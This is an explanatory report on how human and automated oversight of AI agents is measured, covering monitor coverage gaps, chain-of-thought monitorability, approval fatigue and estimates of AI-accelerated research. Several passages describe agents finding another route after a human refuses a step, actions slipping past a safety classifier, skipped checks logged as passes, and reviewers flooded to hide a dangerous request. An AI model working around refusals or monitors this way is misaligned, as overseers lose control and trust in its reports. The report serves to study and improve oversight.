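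Tallam proposes separate metrics for how completely a company has installed the tooling and how well the tooling stops attacks. The first, mediation coverage, is the share of the seven points in the agent's loop that the tooling reaches. The second, the threat foreclosure rate, is the share of a set of attacks that the tooling stops under a given policy. Tallam suggests basing the set on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 629 security test cases in settings such as email and banking.

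Either score can be high while the other is low. Tooling with useless rules at all seven points has full coverage but may stop nothing. Tooling that acts only just before an action has low coverage, but could stop every attack in the set if its rules are good. Full coverage rules out only violations that go undetected because tooling was absent. Tallam has tested a prototype of the decision software but has not yet tested a complete system against live attacks.

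Gaps in mediation matter because harmful actions may be concentrated in them. In the auto-mode stress test that BestHub describes, 93 of the 253 actions never reached the classifier, because auto mode allows some kinds of action without consulting it, including edits to files within the project. The published percentages imply that those 93 included 51 of the 142 actions that auto mode should have stopped, so even a perfect classifier would have missed over a third of the 142.

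Xu measured a more extreme case, in which the system skipped its live checks on builds it considered unsafe to run. Across four runs, which may have shared some builds, it skipped 144 of 895 broken builds and only 1 of 972 working ones. The live checks therefore covered 92% of all builds but only 84% of the broken ones. The system also recorded every skip as a pass. Xu recommends recording whether each check fired, ran without firing, or did not run.

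Success against attacks is closer to what a manager cares about, but it depends heavily on which attacks the testers choose. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared six existing systems for approving agents' commands on two sets of dangerous tasks. Harm occurred in 14.8% to 21.2% of tasks in one set and 35.3% to 94.1% in the other. Neither range estimates how often harm would occur in normal work. Anthropic gives a similar warning about the 7% of attacks that auto mode missed in tests with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company.

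The second set of tasks pairs each dangerous task with a harmless one that has the same request and command, so a system cannot do well on both by blocking everything. More tests should include such pairs. Wu and colleagues found that approvers relying on the text of a command tended to block both versions. On a test with only dangerous tasks, these approvers would have appeared to detect the danger.

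Testers must also decide what counts as a successful attack. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, evaluated software that limits an agent's tools to what the user's request justifies. In their trials with real models, no unsafe action ran to completion, but the software accepted between 9% and 27% of unsafe proposals as drafts, without running them. A company whose reviewers read every draft carefully might reasonably rely on the zero completion rate, but if its reviewers approve nearly everything, it should worry about the draft acceptance rate, which was as high as 27%. Both figures assume complete mediation, meaning that every tool call passes through the software, which the study did not test.

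### Written reasoning as telemetry

Many models work through a problem in a written chain of thought before they answer or act. Software can log this text, and a monitor can check it for signs of misbehaviour. Developers deliberately withhold it from some monitors. Anthropic gives its auto-mode classifier only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The classifier performed worse on the overstepping cases when Anthropic added the agent's own messages and the tools' outputs.

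Researchers evaluate reasoning logs for faithfulness and monitorability. A log is faithful if it reflects what drove the model's answer, and monitorable if a reader can use it to detect or predict the behaviour of interest. Suppose a student copies an answer from a neighbour and hands in a page of failed attempts followed by the correct result. The page is unfaithful because it never mentions the neighbour, but a teacher may still guess from it that the student copied.

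A common test of faithfulness gives a model a question along with a clue to the answer. If the clue changes the model's answer, researchers check whether its reasoning mentions the clue. The 2025 paper *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that this test is too strict, because reasoning can leave out a clue without being unfaithful. The test assumes that a model's internal computation could be written out cleanly, step by step.

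Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, instead examined the internal activity of DeepSeek-14B, a reasoning model, as it judged whether pieces of code had security flaws. They found a pattern that accompanied statements identifying a flaw, then suppressed that pattern while the model worked. The model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they suppressed random patterns. The statement identifying a flaw disappeared in 13 of the 27 cases that had contained one. This suggests that the written statement and the verdict share an internal cause, as they should if the reasoning is faithful. But the evidence is modest, because the difference in verdicts was of borderline statistical significance.

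The same researchers then asked a jury of three OpenAI models to label each piece of the model's reasoning correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jury also saw the code, the model's answer and the correct answer. It was right 42% of the time, while labelling everything "correct" would have been right 53% of the time. Two people given the same material agreed moderately well, so much of the problem lay with the jury. A company that blamed the poor result on unfaithful reasoning might spend months trying to make the model write more honestly, even though the company needed a more accurate jury.

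METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found the opposite. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) tests whether a reader can tell that a model used a clue even when its reasoning does not disclose this. The researchers chose maths problems that a model had failed in all ten attempts, and gave it one of 131 clues. The answers were whole numbers and the problems were not multiple choice, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the clue. For comparison, the researchers collected solutions to problems the model could solve unaided. OpenAI's o3 then read the problem, reasoning and answer, without seeing any clue, and judged whether the model had used one.

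The o3 detector caught 99.3% of the cases in which a model had used a clue, and correctly cleared 96.2% of the others. It still caught 99% on average when the clues were so easy that the models did not need to reason about them, although the models often failed to mention those clues. The detector could therefore monitor models almost as well when their reasoning was unfaithful by the strict test.

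The two properties differed less for more complicated clues. METR examined 21,272 runs in which the models could not have used the clue without writing out some reasoning. A model plausibly both hid the steps and failed to mention the clue in only three of them. This is encouraging for monitoring, because planning serious sabotage probably also takes a lot of reasoning. But using a clue in a maths problem is only a stand-in for sabotage, and the researchers had to write an unusual prompt to make the models use the clues reliably.

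The flag-rate equation also applies to this detector, which wrongly flags 3.8% of honest solutions. If one run in a thousand involved the behaviour it looks for, only about 2.5% of its flags would be correct, so a company would still need a second check before acting on them.

High monitorability does not prove faithfulness either. In another experiment, Li, Ma and colleagues told DeepSeek-14B that an expert endorsed a wrong answer. The expert's opinion changed the model's answer in half of 22 cases, and a monitor that was also given the correct answer identified which ones without error. But a simple rule that used only the final answer did just as well, so the reasoning log made no detectable contribution. Comparing a monitor's accuracy with and without the log is an easy way to check whether the log helps.

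They propose that anyone making a claim about reasoning logs state which links in the argument they have tested and which they have assumed. In their example, a university wants to check whether an AI tutor gives in to false claims of authority. The experiment would support using the monitor to flag swayed answers in similar cases, but not showing students the tutor's reasoning as an account of how it reached its answer.

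## Approvals, overrides and interruptions as measures of human oversight

When a monitor flags an action, the software often prompts a person for a decision and logs the answer. Companies count these approvals, overrides and interruptions to show that humans control their AI agents. But a recorded approval does not prove that anyone read the request.

### Four parts of human oversight

Suppose an AI agent proposes to refund £4,000 to a fraudster, and a clerk has to approve the refund before the money leaves. This requirement prevents the loss only if the software asks the clerk and the clerk reads the request, recognises the fraud and refuses in time. These steps depend on four separate constructs, and a company can do well on one and badly on the others.

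| Construct | What it means | Metric that people often cite | How the metric can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | A person gets the chance to decide | Share of actions with an approval on record | A standing rule approves the action in the person's name |
| Attention | The person looks at what they are deciding | Time spent on each review | The request sits open while the clerk is at lunch |
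| Judgment | The person can tell good actions from bad ones | Override rate | The clerk refuses honest refunds and misses fraudulent ones |
| Timely control | The person can stop a bad action before it does damage | Number of interruptions | The agent has already finished, or finds another way |

Presence is the easiest of the four to log, but people often give permission in advance. In June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without an approval prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions started with these prompts bypassed altogether. A company could truthfully record the resulting actions as authorised by a user, even though nobody saw them before they ran.

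Even an attentive reviewer may not have enough information to judge a request. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in real products show only the raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run "python3 setup.py". The command looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

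Refusing an agent's request may not prevent the damage the refusal was meant to stop. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, points out that agents are designed to look for another way to do the task after a refusal. The alternative may be safer, or it may do the same damage through a command that needs no approval, and the log shows a successful refusal in both cases.

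### The same override rate from good and bad reviewers

An override rate depends on the system's mistakes as well as on the people who review them. Let e be the share of the system's decisions that are wrong, d the share of wrong decisions that reviewers reverse, and w the share of correct decisions that they reverse by mistake. The override rate is then

o = e × d + (1 − e) × w

which has the same form as the flag-rate equation for monitors. Here are three imaginary teams that each review 10,000 decisions:

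| | Team A | Team B | Team C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions that are wrong | 2% | 20% | 0% |
| Wrong decisions that reviewers reverse | 100% | 10% | None to reverse |
| Correct decisions that reviewers reverse | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Overrides | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Wrong decisions that get through | 0 | 1,800 | 0 |

All three teams have an override rate of 2%. Team A's reviewers override every wrong decision and no correct ones, Team B's miss nine errors in ten, and Team C's override only correct decisions.

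Changes in the rate are just as hard to interpret. If Team B trains its reviewers until they catch half of the errors, its override rate rises from 2% to 10%, and the number of errors getting through falls from 1,800 to 1,000. A manager who treats overrides as a sign of trouble would see this improvement as a sharp deterioration.

Approval rates have the same problem. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% Anthropic had reported earlier. Refusals have fallen by more than half, perhaps because the agent proposes fewer bad commands or because people read less. Users reject 39% of Claude's proposed plans, and Anthropic takes the contrast as a sign that many people approve individual prompts by reflex. This is plausible, but a plan also gives people more to disagree with. A developer may reject a safe plan because they prefer a different design, but few people have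 a preference about routine commands such as listing the files in a folder. If only 3% of commands deserve refusal, reviewers who made no mistakes would also approve 97%.

### Anthropic's study of Claude Code users

In February 2026, Anthropic published the largest public study of how people supervise agents, which also measured how long Claude Code works before it stops. The researchers could follow whole sessions in Claude Code. On the public API, which other companies use to build products on Claude, they could see only individual tool calls, and they sampled 998,481 of them. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the underlying data, so Claude classified it. The study covers only Anthropic's models from late 2025 to early 2026, and the Claude Code sessions are overwhelmingly about programming.

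The main results on supervision were these:

| Measure | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Share of sessions in which the user approves everything automatically | About 20% (users with fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (users with 750 sessions) |
| Share of turns that the user interrupts | 5% (users with about 10 sessions) | About 9% (more experienced users) |
| Human interventions per session among Anthropic's own staff | 5.4 (August) | 3.3 (December) |

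A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. The first two rows compare users with different amounts of experience, and the last row compares the same company at two dates.

Each trend has at least four possible explanations: people trust the agent more, they have become better at supervising it, they are tired of supervising it, or the difficulty of their tasks has changed.

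| Explanation | More automatic approval | More interruptions | Fewer interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | Fits | Does not fit on its own, because people who trust an agent should interrupt it less | Fits |
| Skill | Fits, if people learn which actions need no approval | Fits, if people learn to notice trouble | Fits, if people learn to give better instructions |
| Fatigue | Fits | Does not fit on its own, because tired people should interrupt less | Fits, but does not explain why more tasks succeeded |
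| Task difficulty | Fits, if tasks became easier | Fits, if tasks became harder | Fits, if tasks became easier |

The data don't rule out any of three explanations for the rise in automatic approval. Anthropic says the gradual rise suggests "a steady accumulation of trust", but users gradually losing patience with the prompts would produce a similar curve. Anthropic also notes that manual approval was the default, so some users may have taken time to find the setting they wanted.

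The curve may also reflect which users stay with the product more than changes in individual users' behavior. It includes only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study came out five months later had to average about five a day. Such heavy users may have preferred automatic approval from the start.

The rise in interruptions is better evidence for Anthropic's view that experienced users change how they supervise instead of giving up on it. It rules out that experienced users as a group have stopped watching, though some may have. It doesn't show that they watch more closely than beginners. A user who approves actions one by one can refuse a bad one at the prompt, without interrupting. Automatic approval also lets a turn run longer, which leaves more time to interrupt it. If a user has a 0.5% chance of interrupting at each action, the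 chance of an interruption is about 5% in a turn of 10 actions and about 9% in a turn of 19. The whole increase could come from longer turns, and counting interruptions per action would test this.

People also interrupt for reasons that have little to do with safety. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, and interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. In another 7%, they had received enough help to continue alone. Anthropic's list of five common reasons does not include preventing harm, although some of the corrections may have prevented it.

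Interventions by Anthropic's staff fell by 39%, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. If the success rate is right, fatigue alone cannot explain the change, because tired supervisors would not make the agent succeed more often. A shift to easier work is harder to rule out, because the success rate covers only the hardest tasks, while the average number of interventions covers all sessions and would fall if staff started using Claude for more small jobs. Claude also judged which tasks had succeeded, and an agent can complete a task but do something harmful along the way.

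The API data give a rough measure of whether a human was involved. Overall, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a human in the loop. Some form of human involvement appeared in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% of calls on highly complex ones. These figures are upper bounds, because Anthropic's checks found that Claude sometimes classified calls as having human involvement when they had none.

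Anthropic uses these results to argue against rules requiring a person to approve every action. It prefers to ask whether people are in a position to monitor the agent and intervene. Anthropic sells agents, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but there is good evidence that approving every action works badly. The evidence that monitoring and interrupting works well is weaker, because the study did not measure how many harmful actions users stopped.

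### Automation bias and approval fatigue

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Approval fatigue sets in when people answer so many requests that they stop paying close attention to them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, connect both with a problem that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more an automated system does, the less its operators practise, and the less prepared they are when they have to step in. People can therefore become worse at supervising an agent as it improves.

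Anthropic's dangerous-command study is the most direct test of approval fatigue with agents, because it shows how the refusal rate changed as testers answered more prompts. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The later rate is not far above the 3% of all prompts that users refuse in ordinary work, so by then the testers may hardly have been distinguishing dangerous commands from harmless ones.

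This decline could reflect differences between testers rather than fatigue, because each tester saw only one dangerous command. Unless the command appeared at a random point, those who saw it after 50 prompts may have included more people who click quickly. The test environment could also have raised or lowered the overall rate. Testers may have been less careful because none of their own files were at risk, or more careful because they knew that someone was evaluating them.

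Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers refused only six that auto mode allowed. Adding the testers' decisions to auto mode's would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. Human review could add more in practice if the software handled the routine requests and people saw only a few difficult ones.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged. A model classified 6.3% of the manually approved sessions as containing a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have done different work. Also, if the safety software flags more harmless sessions in auto mode, the share of serious ones will be lower there even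 if auto mode prevents nothing.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examines 290 reports of agents mishandling people's files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched to approving everything automatically, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session, and in 31 the prompt did not make clear what the command would do to the files (some reports involved both). The reports cannot show how often approval fails, because people don't report cases where no files were harmed, but they do show that reducing reviewer fatigue would not have prevented every loss.

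*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) uses a model of a reviewer who tires to argue that asking people to review more actions can make a system less safe. In a hypothetical week with ten dangerous actions, the 20 most suspicious requests might include eight of them. A fresh reviewer who sees only those 20 might catch half of the eight, or four. If the software sends 200 requests instead, all ten may be among them, but a tired reviewer who catches a fifth will stop only two. The share of actions reviewed would then be ten times as high, but half as many dangerous actions would be stopped. An attacker can exploit this by flooding the reviewer with harmless requests before sending a dangerous one.

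A better display might make reviewing easier without improving reviewers' decisions. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface helped people find an agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but it did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. A company that measured only review time and reviewers' confidence would have recorded the interface as a clear success.

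### What people do when they oversee agents

Much of the work of supervising an agent never appears as an approval or an override. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, in July and August 2025. The developers set limits before an agent started, such as a list of things it must never delete. They also planned the task with it and reviewed the result. They rarely watched the agent work, and when they did, they mostly skimmed. A good list of limits leaves fewer dangerous requests to refuse, so a careful developer could have a lower override rate than a careless one.

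The developers also used shortcuts when they reviewed finished work. Several treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done, and some took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. How closely they checked depended on the stakes. One developer approved every line of code that would join a larger system, while another was happy to let the agent "just run wild" on a prototype. Averaging the two would not describe the oversight of either project. The sample is small, and agents have improved a lot since the interviews, but the developers were heavy users who probably understood their tools better than most people.

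*The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh's July 2026 report on Data & Society's fieldwork, describes people who check much more thoroughly. Passi and Singh observed biologists and computer scientists who test how well agents do ordinary laboratory tasks. The scientists set the agents tasks and then reviewed the outputs, logs and records of their steps, but did not watch them continuously.

One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The agent was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the group. Its final figures fell within the permitted margin, and the scientists at first thought it had succeeded. When they examined its steps, they found that it had used one fly to represent the whole group, and that fly happened to move at close to the average speed. An attentive reviewer who approved the result after checking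 only the numbers would have missed the error.

In another task, the agent had to label when a walking fly's leg was on the ground and when it was in the air. The lead researcher first looked at a plot of the front legs, because a walking fly's left and right legs should alternate. This check is quick for someone who knows how flies walk, but it would not catch every mistake. The programming language Python numbers items from zero and MATLAB numbers them from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame, and the plot will still look plausible.

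The team also argued about how much of the method to put in the agent's instructions. Detailed instructions prevent errors, but one scientist worried that they could "smuggle a solution" into the test, so that the agent would get credit for the scientists' reasoning. Sparse instructions made the agent's own assumptions easier to see. The team made these choices before the agent acted, so a log of approvals would not record them.

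Reading everything an agent does is rarely practical. Passi and Singh cite a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to work out which two birthplaces of American presidents are farthest apart from west to east. The scientists coped with so much text by knowing which few signs to look for. Finding agents' mistakes was their job, so other users probably find fewer, though these case studies cannot show how many fewer. Passi and Singh recommend that organisations give supervisors time, training and the authority to halt an agent, and warn that people without these may take the blame for failures they could not have prevented.

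### The oversight gap

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) separates three quantities that an override rate mixes together. Oversight demand is how much oversight the work needs. Oversight capacity is the ability to provide it, including expertise, staff and monitoring tools. Oversight achieved is how much actually takes place. The oversight gap is the difference between demand and oversight achieved. Capacity alone does not close the gap, because a company with ten expert reviewers may give them no time to review. The paper is about oversight of AI research, but the distinction applies equally well to refunds.

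It also shows that interpreting the fall in interventions at Anthropic requires an estimate of how many were needed. Anthropic's figures give only the number that people made. Suppose that an average session in August needed six interventions and people made 5.4 of them. If sessions in December needed only 3.7, making 3.3 would be just as good a performance, still about nine in ten. If sessions still needed six, people would be making little more than half, and the number of needed interventions they missed would have grown from 0.6 to 2.7 per session.

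A useful measure of oversight therefore has to include the errors people missed. Chan and colleagues propose that companies record, for samples of AI-generated work, what kind of review it had, which defects it contained, how serious they were, and whether anyone found them during review or only later. This record would show 200 errors found in review for each team, with none found afterwards for Team A and up to 1,800 for Team B.

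This measure is weak because many errors never come to light. If only 90 of Team B's 1,800 missed errors surfaced, its reviewers would seem to have caught 200 of 290, or 69%, when they actually caught 10%. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that detection depends on later testing and monitoring. Comparing levels of review can also mislead, because companies tend to review their riskiest work most carefully. That work may contain more defects than work nobody checked, which would make review look harmful. Randomly assigning some work to different levels of review would remove this bias.

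A company can learn much of what it needs to know about common errors by having an expert recheck a random sample of approved decisions without time pressure. About 18% of the decisions that Team B approved were wrong, so a sample of 100 would contain around 18 errors, while a sample of Team A's would contain none. Such a sample would hardly ever include harms as rare as one in 10,000.

The choice of measure matters most when a company uses it to decide how much freedom an agent should have. The Singapore Consensus recommends relaxing approval requirements for agents that demonstrate reliability. If Team B's reviewers grow tired and catch only 5% of errors, the override rate falls from 2% to 1%. A company that took this as proof of reliability would give the agent more freedom, even though the rate fell because reviewers missed more errors. Rechecking the approved decisions would show that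 19% of them were wrong.

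## Code counts and other measures of AI research speed

How much oversight a company will need next year depends partly on how capable its agents become, and agents at AI companies now help build their successors. The construct here is how much AI speeds up the development of more capable AI, expressed as a ratio. If a company's models improve in six months by as much as they would have improved in a year without AI's help, the speed-up is 2. Nobody can observe how fast the models would have improved without AI, so every estimate of the speed-up involves a guess about that.

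Chan and colleagues give several reasons to worry about a large speed-up. AI could write software that makes the next AI more capable, which could then write better software still. Models that help people build weapons might arrive before defences against those weapons. Safety research may fall behind, because it is harder to tell whether a model has become safer than whether it has become better at maths, especially if the model hides its misbehaviour. Governments take years to respond to a new technology, however quickly it improves.

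A threshold in a safety policy can give a company some warning of this. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which has two conditions. The first is that Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities improving twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research. The second is that the acceleration plausibly comes from AI automating research, not from more computing power or other inputs.

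Tests of particular research tasks no longer give Anthropic much warning. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the best of these tests have saturated, meaning models already score near the maximum and further improvement would hardly show. Anthropic therefore has to look at how much work AI does and how fast its models improve.

### Code written by AI

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that the company added to its codebase. Before February 2025, when Claude Code came out, the share was in the low single digits. This is good evidence that Anthropic's engineers work differently now, but weak evidence about the speed of their research.

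Suppose engineers used to spend half their time writing code and the other half on other necessary work, such as deciding what to build and checking the results. If AI writes all the code instantly and changes nothing else, they finish twice as many projects. If writing code had taken only a fifth of their time, they would finish 1.25 times as many. AI's share of the code is 100% in both cases.

Code output per engineer at least has no ceiling. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity and not quality. The company also says it does not reward people for lines of code, which removes one motive for padding the count.

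A commenter on an analysis by Kwa, a METR researcher, found such a large increase odd. If the half of the work that isn't coding were a strict bottleneck, engineers could at most double their output of code, however fast AI wrote it. Either AI has sped up the other half as well, or engineers now produce more code for each useful result. Both are probably true to some extent. In April 2026, for example, over 800 fixes by Claude made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes were useful, but they did not save Anthropic four years of work, because it would not otherwise have assigned anyone to the job.

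### What programmers' extra code produced

Studies of ordinary programmers show how much of an increase in code can fail to reach users. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, to compare those who adopted AI tools with similar developers who had not. Commits, or saved changes to code, rose by 40% with tools that complete code as the programmer types. The cumulative increase was 140% with agents that work alongside the programmer and 180% with agents that work alone.

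The increases were much smaller at stages closer to a finished product. The figures below also draw on summaries by MIT Sloan and LeadDev, a publication for software managers. The two summaries differ on releases.

| What the researchers counted | Increase with AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 741% |
| Commits | 180% |
| Pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) | 65% |
| Projects | 50% |
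| Releases | 30% (MIT Sloan) or 20% (LeadDev) |

In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately and total usage did not rise at all.

Demirer and colleagues put this down to weak links: people still have to do some of the steps, and those steps hold up the rest. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other, at 0.25. This is low. In a standard economic model with that elasticity,

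output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where A is AI effort and H is human effort, both starting at 1. The equal weights are only for illustration. If A grows without limit and H stays at 1, output rises by just 26%.

Writing more code might increase an AI company's research progress more than it increases app usage. Total app usage depends on how much time people have for apps, whereas a better training method does not need customers. But researchers also have steps they cannot skip, such as waiting for an experiment to finish.

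*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) compares two of the metrics within one software company, using 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year. By April 2026 the share of pull requests that the company labelled as written by AI had risen from almost none to about 90%. The number per developer had roughly doubled, an increase that nobody could have calculated from the AI-written share.

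The target gave developers a reason to split their work into smaller pieces, but He and colleagues found that the extra pull requests were larger. Extra working days accounted for at most a fifth of the gain, so the increase in code was probably real. But each reviewer now had about twice as many pull requests to handle, and people increasingly approved them without comment. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which is reassuring, although reviewers who look less closely may also notice fewer changes that need reversing. He and colleagues consider the results closer to an upper bound than to an industry average, because the company paid for unlimited AI use and encouraged experiments.

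### Asking the staff

Researchers at an AI company can tell whether their work has sped up in ways that a log of code can't record. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 of its researchers. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. That condition is sensible because it excludes jobs like the 800 fixes. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

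But people are poor judges of their own speed. Dubach describes a randomised trial that METR ran in 2025 with 16 experienced programmers and 246 real tasks. The programmers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them 20% faster. AI tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown no longer holds, but there is less reason to think that people's estimates have improved. METR (2026), in a review of Anthropic's risk report from February, thought a similar staff survey gave little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests that an outside party should survey the staff, and that Anthropic should say precisely what speed-up it believes in.

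Even if "four times" were exactly right, progress would not be four times as fast. Models improve because companies train them with more computing power and because researchers find better methods. Finding better methods takes labour and also computing power for experiments. Cotra treats labour and experiments as equally important, which gives roughly

speed-up = c + (1 − c) × √L

where L is the factor by which AI multiplies researchers' labour and c is the share of past progress that came from growth in training compute. If c is one half, a fourfold increase in labour speeds up progress by 1.5 times. Reaching 2 would take a ninefold increase. Cotra's own best guess is about ten, because researchers who move faster also use up the easy ideas sooner.

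Anthropic's staff now informally report a roughly twelvefold gain, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to that guess. The agreement is only weak support for either number. The formula assumes that extra labour can partly make up for a shortage of experiments. If it can't, even a twelvefold gain might not double the rate of progress. Human effort was similarly hard to replace in the programmers' case.

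### Anthropic's index of AI-led research

The index that Anthropic published in September 2026 covers more than code. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic took about 15,000 research tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and grouped them under 542 headings, including 378 of the most specific kind. Claude examined how people do each kind of task and what AI contributes. A separate Claude model then assigned each kind an automation level.

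The levels come from Epoch AI, a research institute that had rated more than sixty research tasks on a scale from 0 to 5. At level 0, AI has no part in the task. At the levels above that, it assists and then collaborates. At level 4 it leads, doing most of the task from a general instruction while a person only supervises. At level 5 it is fully autonomous. In August, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development and was at least a collaborator in over 90%, but none of the work had reached level 5.

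The share of work that Claude led rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, but part of that rise may come from the cut-off at level 4. If a quarter of the work was just short of level 4 in February and just past it in August, the share would rise by 25 points after only a small change in how people worked. The average level across all tasks would show whether this happened.

The index can also miss work that nobody writes down as a task, such as a conversation over lunch in which two researchers drop a bad idea. Narayanan, a computer scientist who has long been sceptical of claims about AI, thinks this kind of work will matter most, because AI can take on anything people understand well enough to specify, leaving them the parts in between that are hard to formalise but still essential. He therefore distinguishes between delegating a task, automating it, automating the whole process,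 and making faster progress. For decades, individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has, by most measures, slowed down.

*When AI builds itself* contains the opposite argument. Most progress in AI is incremental. Researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Claude is good at this, so research could speed up a lot even if people kept making all the big choices. Anthropic also sees signs that Claude's judgement is improving. It took 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked models what they would have done next. A Claude judge that knew how the session ended preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. But Anthropic acknowledges that it picked these moments because the researcher chose badly, so the result doesn't mean that Claude generally has better judgement than researchers.

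The index measures who does the work, not how quickly the models improve, so neither side can use it to settle the question. Claude's ratings of its own work also need checking against those of other raters.

### METR's assessment

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) starts with the models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a small METR team worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, putting in as many hours as two or three full-time employees. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let the team use its models for free for the work.

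The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one capability score. METR found that the scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio was 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been understated, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true ratio were 1.3 or 3.

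This is much better evidence than a count of code, because neither unneeded code nor an engineer's feeling of being busy raises a capability score. METR also had results for models not available to the public. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. These results also made it harder to argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace.

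Capability scores can rise faster for reasons other than AI speeding up research. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration in three of four capability measures, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. People could have invented that method without help from AI. A company might also have bought more chips, but *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the recent change. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but that other factors probably mattered in late 2025. If AI caused 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, then AI alone would have produced a speed-up of about 1.7.

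Readers cannot check the reasons for the 80% because Anthropic, which had the right to redact any non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It did this to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could disclose the redactions and list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. Mowshowitz infers that the full case is stronger than the public one. That may be right, but METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a reader who saw all of it might still be unsure.

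The score is also narrower than the construct. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and Lorica points out that it may not carry over to messier work. A model could improve quickly at maths and programming but slowly at running a long project with vague goals. The score also does not measure whether safety research is keeping up.

Chan and colleagues propose that companies compare how far AI has automated safety research with how far it has automated capabilities research. This comparison is one use of a set of 14 metrics, which also cover the oversight gap. The table shows five of the metrics and an example of how each could mislead.

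| Metric | What it could help to show | What else could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised comparisons of people working with and without AI | The effect on speed, without relying on impressions | People keep back the tasks on which they least want to lose AI |
| How researchers spend their time | Which human steps hold up the work | A new project needs more planning |
| Number of researchers | Whether the company needs fewer people | A rival hires some of them |
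| Share of research spending that goes on capital, such as computers | Whether machines are replacing labour | The price of chips rises |
| Use of AI in high-stakes decisions | Whether people still make the most important choices | The company changes its definition of "high-stakes" |

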